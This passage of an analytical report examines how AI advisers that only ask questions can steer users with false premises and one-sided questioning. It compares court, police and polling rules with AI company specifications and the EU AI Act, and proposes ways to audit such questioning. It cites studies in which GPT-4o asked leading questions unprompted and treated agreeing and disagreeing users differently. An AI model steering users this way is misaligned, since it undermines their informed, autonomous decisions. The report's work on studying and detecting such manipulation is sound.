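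This defence works only if Idris is willing to change his mind. If he ignores the wedding cakes and asks Marta whether she likes fresh air, he isn't using the questions to find his mistakes. An AI may have no opinion to change, but its next question can still depend on the last answer. An assistant instructed to increase support for the closure could adapt its questions to Marta's answers, but it would keep steering her toward support whatever she said. The defence therefore doesn't cover that assistant, even if its questions sound just like his.

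Proposals for Socratic AI advisers avoid leading users to a predetermined conclusion. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, suggest using AI instead of drugs and other biotechnology to help people become more moral. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could do this better than human instruction only if it made people better able to decide for themselves, rather than directly influencing their behaviour. The assistant that Lara and Deckers describe would also provide facts and point out errors in reasoning, so it belongs to the loose case, in which the AI does more than ask questions.

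The rival to the Socratic assistant is an adviser that learns a person's values and recommends what to do. A researcher interviewed by Nautilus called the Socratic version more promising, because following recommendations doesn't make people better at deciding. At the time of the interview, nobody had developed the Socratic version commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara. The claim that it protects independence therefore mostly describes what its designers would aim for. To test the claim, researchers would need to check whether people made better decisions afterwards without the assistant.

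Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also discuss Leuenberger's argument that personalised advisers may limit people's moral development by extrapolating from what they already believe. An adviser that asks only about Marta's existing values could help her make her vote consistent with her concern for shopkeepers, but never ask about children with asthma who live on the high street. Her view would be more coherent but still leave out an important consideration.

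Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think that on topics such as abortion, people also need to meet a serious opponent. In their prototype, CONSIDER, one AI agent helps users state their position, another draws up an opposing set of values, and a third argues from those values. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026, but the researchers have not yet tested whether it clarifies people's values as intended.

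CONSIDER makes many more assertions than a Socratic adviser, but it may be easier to resist because its users know which side it is on and can attack its arguments. A Socratic adviser that is supposed to have no side gives them less to argue with. However, Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry that open disagreement could entrench people's views or lead them to treat the conversation as a contest. People who would become defensive with an opponent might examine their beliefs more honestly when asked about them.

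### What fair questioning requires

Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying what worries people about an influence and asking whether it is really a problem. Laws have their own tests, but the accounts and cases above suggest four things to look for when an AI asks questions: whether the questions' presuppositions are true or shared, whether the AI is open about its aim, whether it chooses questions even-handedly, and whether it will answer questions in return.

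A question's presuppositions should be true or already shared, and preferably both. If Marta and the assistant both assume that most customers drive, a question based on this might repeat a mistake but doesn't introduce one. If trade did rise elsewhere, asking her why doesn't misinform her, but she still can't tell what the claim is based on. When a claim could decide the matter, as this one could, the assistant should ask whether she has seen any figures before asking her to explain the rise.

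The street epistemologist isn't open about their aim. To be open about its own, an AI has to disclose what its developers trained it to do and what the organisation using it has told it to achieve. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations would mislead people by saying "I'm here to help you reflect." People who know the aim may still change their minds almost as much as people who don't, as happened in the conspiracy dialogues. But they can refuse the conversation or ask for another opinion, and having that choice matters even if few of them use it.

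An even-handed assistant should be equally likely to ask about an important weakness whichever side has it. It doesn't need to ask the same number of questions about each side, because some views have more weaknesses than others. A therapist, for example, doesn't need to spend half the session looking for evidence that the client's friend hates her. The assistant in Marta's conversation would fail this standard, because it wouldn't have tested her reasons as hard if she had started out supporting the closure.

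Readiness to answer back means answering when someone asks, "How do you know?" or "What do you think?" A questioner who never has to answer can test other people's assumptions without exposing any of their own. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus complains that Socrates prefers asking questions because it is easier than answering them. Rossi also warns that people sometimes need information or a clear answer, and that they should be free to disagree or end the inquiry.

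Influence that fails one of these tests isn't always wrong overall. Suppose someone is about to send their savings to a fraudster, and an assistant asks only questions that raise doubts. Most philosophers accept that preventing serious harm can outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone. But the assistant could usually just say that the message looks like a scam. That is more honest, so one-sided questions are excusable only if speaking plainly has already failed or would clearly make things worse.

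In the strict case, an assistant can only ask questions, so it can't say plainly that something is a scam or what its own aim is. Its developer could state the aim on the screen before the conversation begins, but the assistant still couldn't answer a user who challenged a particular question. It therefore can't pass all four tests unless somebody else is available to answer for it.

A simple exception would solve much of this. The assistant could ask questions for most of the conversation but answer directly whenever the user asked it to. If Marta had typed "Did trade really go up?", it would have had to tell her that it didn't know.

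## Existing rules on leading questions and on steering by AI

Courts, police forces and polling organisations have dealt with the risks of questioning for much longer than AI developers have. Their rules rarely ban particular wording outright. They depend mostly on who is asking whom, so a leading question that is improper from one lawyer can be routine from another.

### Questions in court

Under Rule 611(c) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, lawyers should not ask leading questions on direct examination, when they question a witness they have called, "except as necessary to develop the witness's testimony". The judge should ordinarily allow leading questions on cross-examination, when the other side questions that witness.

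Witnesses usually want to help the side that called them, so they may go along with whatever its lawyer suggests. *§ 20.03 Leading Questions* explains that the law assumes a witness is less open to suggestion on cross-examination. That assumption fails when a patient suing a doctor calls the doctor as a witness, because the doctor's own lawyer then does the cross-examination. In that case the lawyer shouldn't ask leading questions. The committee that drafted the rule on leading questions called this cross-examination "in form only and not in fact", in a note quoted by the New York State Bar Association. But lawyers may lead a witness they have called if that person is hostile or is close to the other side, such as an opponent's employee or girlfriend.

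Lawyers can object separately to a loaded question on the ground that it assumes facts not in evidence, including on cross-examination. The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct also forbid a lawyer at trial to "allude to any matter" that admissible evidence won't support, in questions as well as statements. A cross-examiner may therefore suggest an answer, but needs grounds for the premise. On cross-examination, "Wouldn't the street be pleasanter without cars?" would be acceptable in form, but the question about why trade went up would not be until somebody had produced evidence of the increase.

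These rules depend heavily on the judge and the opposing lawyer. Trial judges have broad discretion over leading questions, and according to the State Bar of Michigan, an appeal court can reverse them only for a clear abuse that caused substantial prejudice. The main protection is that the opposing lawyer can object before the witness answers. Jurors will still have heard the question, so judges commonly instruct them that lawyers' questions are not evidence.

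### Police interviews

A police interview often has no judge or opposing lawyer, so good practice restricts questions more tightly than in court. Police in England and Wales adopted the PEACE model in the early 1990s, after courts had overturned several notorious convictions that rested on unreliable confessions. PEACE stands for planning and preparation; engage and explain; account, clarify and challenge; closure; and evaluation. Interviewers first ask for an account in the person's own words, then fill gaps with open questions and more specific ones. They challenge inconsistencies only after hearing the account and treat leading questions as a last resort.

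One reason to restrict leading questions is that they can alter memories, as Loftus's question about a nonexistent barn did. Another is that they can reveal evidence to the person being questioned. If a suspect mentions a red scarf that the police have never made public, that suggests first-hand knowledge, but it is very weak evidence if an officer has already asked about "the red scarf".

The Méndez Principles, which an international group of experts published in 2021, promote similar methods worldwide. They are named after Juan Méndez, a former United Nations special rapporteur on torture, and are meant to replace coercion and the pursuit of confessions with rapport and open questions. They also favour recording interviews. A recording lets a defence lawyer find a bad question later and show where a detail came from, though it can't stop the question from being asked.

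Protocols for interviewing children go further, because children may assume that an adult already knows the answer. In the best-known protocol, developed by researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, the interviewer tells the child that it is fine to say "I don't know" and to correct mistakes. The child then practises, for example by answering what he would say if somebody called him, a five-year-old boy, a two-year-old girl. This teaches the child to reject a false premise before the important questions begin. Most of the interview then consists of invitations such as "Tell me everything that happened." If the interviewer eventually has to offer a detail or a choice of answers, they then return to an open question so that the child can add something the interviewer did not supply.

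American trial practice seems more permissive, since the advisory committee for Rule 611(c) accepted leading questions to children on direct examination. But by the time of a trial, the child has usually given an earlier account to compare with the testimony, and the other side can object. A leading question at a first interview could contaminate the only account there is. English judges can stop a cross-examiner from asking a young child questions like "You didn't see him, did you?", because a child may accept a suggestion even when it comes from the other side.

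### Polls that aren't polls

Polling organisations condemn push polls. The American Association for Public Opinion Research considers them campaigning disguised as research, and says the signs of one include calls to very large numbers of voters, only a few questions, and no analysis of the answers.

The association does not object to every poll that includes criticism of a candidate. Campaigns often test messages by reading negative claims to a small sample and recording how people react. A voter who heard the same sentence from a message tester and a push pollster couldn't tell from the wording which caller wanted the answer. The two differ in how many people they call and what they do with the replies.

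New Hampshire's law on push polling covers calls that sound like independent surveys and ask questions that "state, imply, or convey" information about an opposing candidate. The caller must identify the candidate who benefits. Without the words "imply, or convey," a campaign could avoid the law by phrasing every accusation as a question.

### Who knows, who is suggestible and who can object

These institutions seem to rely on much the same reasoning. When the person answering knows the facts, the questioner should avoid supplying them. The more suggestible that person is, the more open the questions should be. Leading questions are safer when an opponent can object or present the other side. A push poll lacks this safeguard because the candidate it attacks isn't on the call to respond.

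Marta's conversation is more like a police interview than a cross-examination. She knows why she drives into town, so the assistant should ask open questions about that. She doesn't know what happened to trade elsewhere, and nobody present can challenge the suggestion that it rose. Her one advantage is that a text chat leaves a transcript.

Courtroom practice is a poor model for an AI because a cross-examiner's questions are meant to help a judge or jury decide, and it doesn't matter much whether the witness's own opinions change. When an AI questions Marta, she both answers the questions and decides what to believe. The rule that lets lawyers ask leading questions assumes a separate audience, a judge and an opponent, so it doesn't by itself justify an AI's asking them.

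### What the rules for AI cover

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI's models should behave, and Anthropic's constitution does the same for its model Claude. Neither document is law, but the European Union's AI Act is, and its Article 5(1)(a) bans some forms of manipulation. The table applies each rule to two kinds of questions-only dialogue. In one, the AI asks about something false as if it were true. In the other, each question is fair, but all of them test the same side.

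| Rule | Operative words | False premise | One-sided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on lying | "intentionally untrue statements" | No | No |
| OpenAI on steering | "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" | Yes, if it serves the assistant's own agenda | Yes, on the same condition |
| Anthropic on truthfulness | "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true" | No | No |
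| Anthropic on deception | "create false impressions" | Yes, if the AI is trying to | Yes, on the same condition |
| Anthropic on manipulation | "bypass their rational agency" | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Possibly, on the same condition |

Rules against false statements don't cover either kind of question, because a question isn't a statement. Rules about false impressions or impaired decisions can cover both, because those rules concern the effect on the listener.

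OpenAI's rule on lying goes beyond the words in the table and bars the assistant from deliberately withholding information when that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. If the assistant knew that it had no figures on trade, keeping quiet about this while Marta explained the rise could count as lying by omission. But the rule is a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a bot not to admit that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI wants the bot to answer that it isn't sure. If the rule lets a developer arrange a misleading answer, it is unlikely to stop the developer from arranging a misleading question.

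### False impressions

The rule against deception in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers questions much better than its rule on truthfulness. The forbidden methods include "deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature". A false presupposition is a kind of deceptive framing, and testing only one side of Marta's view is selective emphasis.

In another passage, Anthropic writes that the honesty principles "solely pertain to Claude's own assertions". In context, Anthropic is explaining that these principles don't decide whether Claude may help a user with work involving deception, such as a report on manipulation tactics. Taken literally, the passage would also exclude a dialogue made up only of questions, but that reading would contradict the rule itself, because Anthropic lists actions among the ways Claude could deceive someone. It would still be safer to mention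 questions explicitly.

A bigger gap is that the rule forbids Claude to *try* to create a false impression, but an AI can create one without trying. Anthropic's rule that Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has" may cover this case. A question that assumes a rise in trade conveys a good deal of confidence, whatever the reason for asking it.

Anthropic also gives an example that helps separate acceptable presuppositions from deceptive ones. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the framework is clear from context and the user can always ask whether Claude thinks tarot can predict anything. The question about trade fails the first condition, since nothing indicated to Marta that the rise was only an assumption. An assistant that never answers questions would also fail the second.

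The definition of manipulation is harder to apply because it relies on the idea of bypassing reason, which fits questions poorly. Anthropic's separate ban on "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases" is more useful, because an assistant that relied on people's habit of answering questions instead of objecting to them would be exploiting such a weakness. Anthropic's examples of legitimate influence are sharing evidence, demonstrations, accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, and well-reasoned arguments. Questions aren't among them, but a question that draws attention to a real flaw functions much like an argument.

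OpenAI's rule on steering fits Marta's conversation most closely. The assistant must not "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", directly or indirectly, and one-sided questioning is an obvious way to do this indirectly.

However, one of OpenAI's own examples shows how easy it is to miss selective questioning. A user who is no longer sure about a boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. In the approved reply, the assistant leaves the decision to the user, then suggests thinking back to when things started to change and asks what felt different. OpenAI labels this as supporting the user's autonomy, and it is better than the rejected reply, which tells the user to leave. But the assistant asks only about the relationship's decline. The reply would be more even-handed if it also asked what the user still values in the relationship.

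An assistant that only asks questions can also break these rules by leaving things out. OpenAI counts "refusal to engage with controversial topics" as a possible form of steering, and Anthropic criticises deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy. An assistant that answered "What do you think?" with another question could violate both. This is less of a problem if the user asked for a questions-only exercise, since both companies let users change many defaults.

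### When somebody else has the agenda

OpenAI's rule on steering covers an agenda of the assistant's "own", but an agenda is most likely to come from the organization that deploys the assistant. If a council builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model and tells it to win support for the closure, the agenda is the council's, so the rule doesn't cover it.

OpenAI generally lets developers choose the model's point of view. In another example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI wants it to comply. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, and relies on its usage policies to deal with some forms of intentional deception. It also promises not to let its models be used for manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes". Covert questioning before a local vote might break that promise, but OpenAI could act only if it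 detected the questioning.

Marta would have more protection in ChatGPT itself. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it will never use its own hidden instructions there to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The second commitment would rule out training a chatbot to ask about people's grievances just to keep them talking.

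Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, switch off Claude's default of giving balanced perspectives, for example to provide openly one-sided material for debate practice. But operators can't tell Claude to use "genuinely deceptive tactics that could harm users". A council could therefore probably have an openly campaigning chatbot, but not one that pretended to be neutral and asked about invented facts. The council could still argue that changing someone's mind about a street isn't harm.

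An operator can also keep its instructions confidential. Claude may then refuse to reveal them, but it shouldn't deny that they exist. A suspicious user could therefore find out that there are instructions by asking, provided that Claude is allowed to answer.

### Revisions in 2026

OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". The phrase most naturally refers to premises in a user's message. If Marta asked why trade had gone up elsewhere, a good assistant would check whether it had. The same standard would be just as useful for the assistant's own questions, and would cover a false premise even if nobody meant it to mislead. The notes list no change to the rule on steering.

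A rule in these documents doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI describes the Model Spec partly as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what its models do. In March 2026 it released test scenarios to check how closely they comply. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. It adds on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that the document applies to its main, general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anyone using a specialised interviewing model would need to check which rules apply to it.

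### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if the technique meets two conditions. It must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

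Nothing in this list requires the AI to assert anything. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 associate deceptive techniques with false or misleading information, so loaded questions could count as deceptive. To be covered, one-sided questions with no false premise would have to count as manipulative, which the guidelines associate with undermining a person's autonomy and free choice. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide. A tutor or coach that asks questions for a purpose its users understand is therefore unlikely to break the rules.

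The article covers techniques with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and according to the Act's preamble, the company doesn't need to have intended significant harm. A chatbot that learned harmful questioning tactics during training would therefore not automatically be exempt. Lawyers could still dispute whether it used them "purposefully", since that word might suggest that the company has to intend the manipulation.

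Marta's conversation would almost certainly fall outside the ban, because changing her vote on a street closure is unlikely to cause the kind of harm the Act covers, such as serious damage to someone's health or finances. Other questions could fall within it. Suppose an investment chatbot asks a pensioner what he would do with the extra income, which of his savings he could move first, and why he thinks earlier investors did so well. There were no earlier investors, and he loses his savings. The chatbot has asserted nothing, but it has used false premises to lead him to a ruinous decision.

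Article 5(1)(b) also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, where significant harm is likely. Like the protocols for interviewing children, this ban gives more protection to people who may find it harder to resist influence. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

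To win the pensioner's case under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would have to show that the questions led him to a decision he would not otherwise have taken. The regulator could point to the false premises in the transcript, but the company could reply that the pensioner had been planning to invest anyway.

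## How to audit an AI's questions

To prove the pensioner's case, a regulator would need a way to measure how a chatbot's questions affect beliefs. Auditors usually count a persuasive chatbot's factual claims and check them, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their political experiments. Someone who checked Marta's conversation this way would find no claims and therefore no errors, even though she came away believing in a rise in trade that may never have happened.

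An auditor can read transcripts for hidden premises, compare how the AI treats users with opposite views, and run trials to see how the questions affect people's beliefs. Each check is slower and more expensive than the one before, but the later ones can detect steering that the earlier ones miss.

### Reading the transcripts

For each question the AI asks, the auditor writes down what the user would accept by answering it directly, then searches the earlier conversation to see whether the user had already said or agreed to it. Next, the auditor checks whether that assumption is true. Finally, they judge how strongly the wording pushes the user towards a particular answer.

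Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey (2022), in *Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions*, offer a scale for this last step, the cleanness rating. They designed it for researchers who interview people about their experiences and want the answers to come from the interviewee. Raters look for words that the interviewee hasn't used, for presuppositions, and for evaluations such as "Exactly right!" They then put each thing the interviewer said into one of six categories.

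| Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Classically clean | Questions built from the person's own words and near-universal ideas, such as "And then what happened?" |
| Clean repeat | An accurate repetition of the person's words, with no question |
| Contextually clean | Questions that only introduce the topic or follow the logic of what the person said |
| Mildly leading | Questions or statements that suggest an answer, where the reply shows no sign of it |
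| Strongly leading | Questions or statements that strongly suggest an answer, where the reply may have followed it |
| Other | "Mm-hmm", remarks about the interview itself, and replies to the person's questions |

Open questions can be strongly leading. Cairns-Lee and colleagues rate a textbook interview in which a woman describes getting angry with her grandmother. The interviewer asks, "What is this feeling like, that you have to let something out?" She replies that she feels "like it has to come out", which is so close to the question that nobody can tell whether the idea was hers. By contrast, "Is there anything else about that?" is a closed question but suggests nothing.

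An auditor might fill in the following table for Marta.

| Question | What a direct answer accepts | Had Marta said so? | Is it true? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes you think most customers drive there? | She thinks most customers drive | Only by implication | Yes | Mildly leading |
| Has traffic ever put you off going? | Nothing disputed | – | – | Mildly leading |
| Wouldn't the street be more pleasant without cars? | Nothing disputed | – | – | Strongly leading |
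| Why did trade go up in the towns that have already done this? | Trade went up there | No | Unknown | Strongly leading |
| How do you feel about the vote now? | She has a view on the vote | Yes | Yes | Contextually clean |

Even the assistant's fairest question attributed to Marta a belief she hadn't stated. The question about traffic introduced a new subject, but she mentioned the two December trips herself, so there is little reason to doubt that the answer was hers.

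The scale needs some changes before an auditor can use it on an AI. Because the rating depends partly on the reply, the trade question would get a milder rating if Marta had seen through it. That makes sense for a researcher deciding which answers to trust. But the AI asked the same question either way, so an auditor judging the AI's conduct should rate each question before reading the answer. The auditor should also count clean repeats separately, because the AI isn't supposed to repeat or summarise anything in a questions-only dialogue.

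A claim can also start in the AI's question and come back in the user's words. Marta said that people linger when they can walk about, but only to explain a rise in trade that the assistant had presupposed. If the assistant then asked, "What else happens when people linger?", a rater would see only Marta's words in the question. The auditor therefore has to trace each idea back to whoever introduced it, and mark any later questions that depend on a loaded one.

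An auditor also shouldn't pass an AI's questions just because they get a high cleanness rating. Cairns-Lee and colleagues report that experienced practitioners of their method keep about 90% of what they say clean, but these practitioners aim to record what somebody thinks, not to test it. "Is one failed shop enough to show that?" would get a poor rating because it introduces a doubt the person hadn't expressed, yet this kind of question helped people spot bad arguments in Danry's experiment.

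### How well people and models do this

Checking whether a presupposition is true is hard to automate. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, gave language models presuppositions whose truth was known. With web search, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of the false ones about general facts, but also 24% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones and 69% of the true ones. The models seem to reject whatever they can't confirm.

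This matters because most presuppositions are true. Wang and colleagues found false presuppositions in about 13% of 100 questions that real users had asked chatbots. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 presuppositions, of which 130 are false. With Gemini's accuracy on general facts, the program would catch about 122 of the false ones but also flag about 206 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. With Gemini's accuracy on cancer, about five-sixths would be wrong.

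Such a program could still be useful for screening, since it would miss only about 8 of the 130 false premises, but a person would have to review everything it flagged. False premises may be more or less common in an AI's questions to users than in users' questions to an AI, and newer models may be better at checking premises. If nobody can establish whether a premise is true, the auditor could apply the courtroom rule against assuming facts not in evidence and ask whoever runs the AI to show what the premise is based on.

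Trained people agree fairly well on a question's type. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children's Advocacy Centers*, coders sorted 6,653 questions that children were asked into four types, including leading questions, with a kappa of 0.85. In *Online Simulation Training of Child Sexual Abuse Interviews With Feedback*, kappa was 0.63 for 1,475 questions from simulated interviews.

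*Origin and Development of the Cleanness Rating* cites a review of 19 interviews in which the cleanness rating averaged 0.72 on a related measure of agreement. Cairns-Lee et al. find it useful to discuss with colleagues any question on the border between contextually clean and mildly leading, or between mildly and strongly leading. These borders matter most in an audit, so at least two people should rate each transcript and report how often they disagreed.

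Models make some of these judgements better than others. In *What do you say?* (2025), a study of interviews with students, GPT-4o agreed closely with human coders on which questions were open (kappa 0.82) and which were closed (0.75). It did not reach the required 0.7 for follow-up questions or for questions that reframed what a student had said, so a person had to code those. A coder can usually recognise an open question from its wording, but has to compare a follow-up or a reframing with what came before. An auditor has to make the same kind of comparison to decide whether Marta had already accepted a premise.

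A high rate of agreement between an AI labeller and a human coder can also mean very little. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 452 people in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the transcripts, and one label was for questions that assume a premise and guide the user to confirm it. Gemini and the human coder agreed on whether a transcript contained any such questions in 89.5% of 19 test transcripts. But the human coder had found them in all 19, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Labelling each question separately would have been a better test.

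The coder found at least one leading question in each of the 19 conversations, although the researchers had not told GPT-4o to ask leading questions or to persuade anyone. They had told it to keep its replies short and the conversation going, and in two of the three conditions to maintain a position.

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to count an AI interviewer's leading questions, including any that might "suggest a desired answer, embed an assumption, or steer the participant". This would help a company choose between interviewers, but the count doesn't show which way the questions lead. An interviewer that led ten people one way and ten the other would score the same as one that led all twenty the same way.

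### Comparing users who disagree

An AI can steer people even when all its questions get good ratings. If the assistant asked Marta, "Is there anything else about the December traffic?", the question would use her words and suggest no answer, but it would also ask for more reasons on one side. An auditor can't tell from her transcript whether the assistant would have been as selective with a supporter of the closure, so the auditor has to test it with supporters too.

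An auditor could make up 100 pairs of users. In each pair, one user opposes closing a high street to cars and the other supports it, but they are equally confident, write in the same style and have equally good reasons. For instance, the opponent says a cousin's shop lost customers after a closure, and the supporter says a cousin's shop gained them. Each user has one conversation with the AI, and the auditor records whether the AI ever asks the user to name a doubt about their own view.

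The AI asks 70% of the opponents and 40% of the supporters for doubts. A standard calculation for comparing two percentages gives a plausible gap of 17 to 43 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 pairs, the range would be about 1 to 59 points, and we would learn very little about how one-sided the AI was.

The gap might arise because the AI challenges anyone who opposes a proposal, whatever the proposal is, rather than because it favors one side. The auditor can check by repeating the test with the same users and a plan to keep the street open to cars, which turns the opponents into supporters. If the AI still asks the pro-car users to name doubts more often, it is treating the two sides of the street debate differently. If the gap reverses, the AI tends to question whoever opposes the proposal.

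Because the AI's questions depend on the replies, an audit needs someone or something to play the users. Language models can do this cheaply, and Ivey and colleagues offer some evidence that the results carry over to people. They tested five AI interviewers on three topics, with simulated participants and 450 real ones. Across 12 measures, the simulated results predicted the real ones with an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

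Their simulated participants vary in six traits, including how much they know, how well they remember and how much they say. Opinion isn't one of the six, so an auditor would have to add it and vary only that within each pair, keeping the other traits equal. Readiness to accept a suggestion isn't included either, so simulated users can help count an AI's leading questions but can't show how many people would go along with them.

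The largest test of this kind on everyday AI conversations is *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026). The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from Reddit posts on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations. A model then checked the AI's replies for 40 persuasion techniques. In conversations where nobody had told the AI to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, and 69% contained an appeal to logic.

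A score that nearly every reply reaches can't separate harmless replies from worrying ones, and Poungpeth and colleagues note that using a technique doesn't make a message persuasive. Their audit might register Socratic questions, which a count of claims would miss, because one of its labels is "reflective thinking". But it would give a fair question and a loaded one the same label. It also doesn't record whether a premise is true or which side the AI is testing, and it can't show a change of belief because no people took part.

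Two of its findings are useful for designing a matched test. The techniques varied a lot with the topic but little with the user's style of reply, so an auditor with a limited budget should add topics before adding personalities. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, reflective thinking fell by about 18 percentage points, to 3.7% of replies. Models told to persuade seem to turn to arguments, so an auditor testing how well a model can persuade through questions will have to restrict it to questions.

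Frantzi and colleagues report the closest real case to the invented 70% and 40%. When GPT-4o had to maintain that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons of 91.7% of the users who agreed with it and 24.5% of those who disagreed. When it had to maintain the opposite, the figures were 95.0% and 82.7%. This wasn't a matched test, because the two sides may have given different kinds of reasons, and addressing reasons isn't the same as asking for doubts. But someone who read only one user's conversation couldn't have known that GPT-4o treated other users so differently.

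Simulated users can also check whether the AI meets two of the other standards for fair questioning: being open about its aim and answering users' questions. Halfway through a conversation, the user asks, "Did trade really go up?" or "Has anyone told you to change my mind?" The auditor then compares the answers with the AI's instructions.

An AI can ask both sides for doubts equally often and still steer beliefs. If it asks 70% of the people on each side, it could be drawing everyone towards the middle. It might also ask one side "Any doubts?" and ask the other about the weakest point in their case. The auditor could have people rate how searching each question is, but only a trial can show how the questions affect people's beliefs.

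### Testing what people believe afterwards

An audit can start from the trial already described for measuring a change of belief, with neutral questions before and after the conversation, a control group and a delay. It should add claims that the auditor knows to be true or false. For example, participants might rate ten true and ten false statements about town centres, which would show whether the AI's questions weaken false beliefs more than true ones.

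The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to find. For the same 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, the sample-size formula used earlier simplifies to this number of people per group:

15.7 / *d*²

| Effect in standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.36 | 120 |
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 |

Velez and colleagues found the largest effect in the table for one openly persuasive conversation and the smallest for eight weeks of covert persuasion. An auditor would need about 240 people to detect questioning as powerful as the open conversation, and more than 27,000 to detect questioning as weak as the covert persuasion. Few outside researchers can recruit that many, but a company with millions of users could easily.

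A small trial that finds nothing is poor evidence that an AI is harmless. With 120 people per group, an auditor would detect an effect of 0.20 only about a third of the time. Reports should give the range of effects that the trial could not rule out, as well as whether the result was significant.

Testing whether questions weaken false beliefs more than true ones takes even more people. If different participants rate the true and false statements, there are four groups instead of two, and random variation in each makes the comparison less precise. An auditor would need about 780 people per group, or about 3,100 in total, to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Having everyone rate both kinds of statement would usually reduce that number.

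### When there is no agreed answer

Marta's vote depends partly on values, so an auditor can't mark it right or wrong. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an AI's influence with that of a process many people would consider fair. It uses the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree with each other, and answers the survey again.

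Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed some of the proposals, while the rest talked about travel. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with an AI, but not after people talked about travel.

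The AI conversations, however, left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans effectively unchanged. It widened by 0.03 points on a 0-to-10 scale, whereas in the polls it had shrunk by 0.31 points. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have agreed with users too readily, though they did not test this.

They found no significant overall differences between the six models' effects. But with 4,088 people spread over 12 topics and six models, only about 43 discussed each topic with each model. By the formula above, a simple comparison of two models on one topic could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for a single conversation.

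DeliberationBench would miss much of what matters to an auditor of questions. The models could state facts and arguments as well as ask questions, so the results don't show the effect of the questions alone. The benchmark also compares people's resulting opinions without checking how the AI changed them. An AI would do well on it if its questions about invented facts moved people in the same direction as a deliberative poll. The benchmark also needs a recent deliberative poll on the same issue, which Marta's town is unlikely to have held.

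An audit needs to measure users' beliefs, not just ask how a conversation felt. Participants in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment rated GPT-5 well below most of the other models, although its effect on their views was similar. Frantzi and colleagues found that people considered flattering conversations more persuasive, but flattery was not associated with how far their opinions moved. Users may therefore be wrong about whether an AI influenced them.

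### When the evidence is one-sided

The two sides of an issue often don't deserve the same questions, though a matched test seems to assume they do. Suppose one user believes smoking causes lung cancer and another believes it doesn't. An AI that asked both equally often what doubts they had would be treating a settled question as open. The same objection applies to DeliberationBench, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, because an AI might give people better information than a poll did and rightly move their views in the opposite direction from the poll.

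The auditor can partly avoid this by having both users make the same mistake. The first user might say that smoking causes cancer because an uncle who smoked died of it, and the second that it doesn't because an uncle smoked until he was ninety-five. Both rely on one relative, so a fair questioner should ask both whether one case is enough. It can then ask the second user about the wider evidence without being biased.

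Someone still has to judge which errors are equally bad. If the topic is a local street closure, where people disagree about how to weigh trade against clean air, the auditor's opinions could affect that judgment. It would help to have supporters and opponents write the pairs together and agree on them before the test. The auditor should also publish the pairs so that critics can point out any that are unequal.

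### Hidden aims and private conversations

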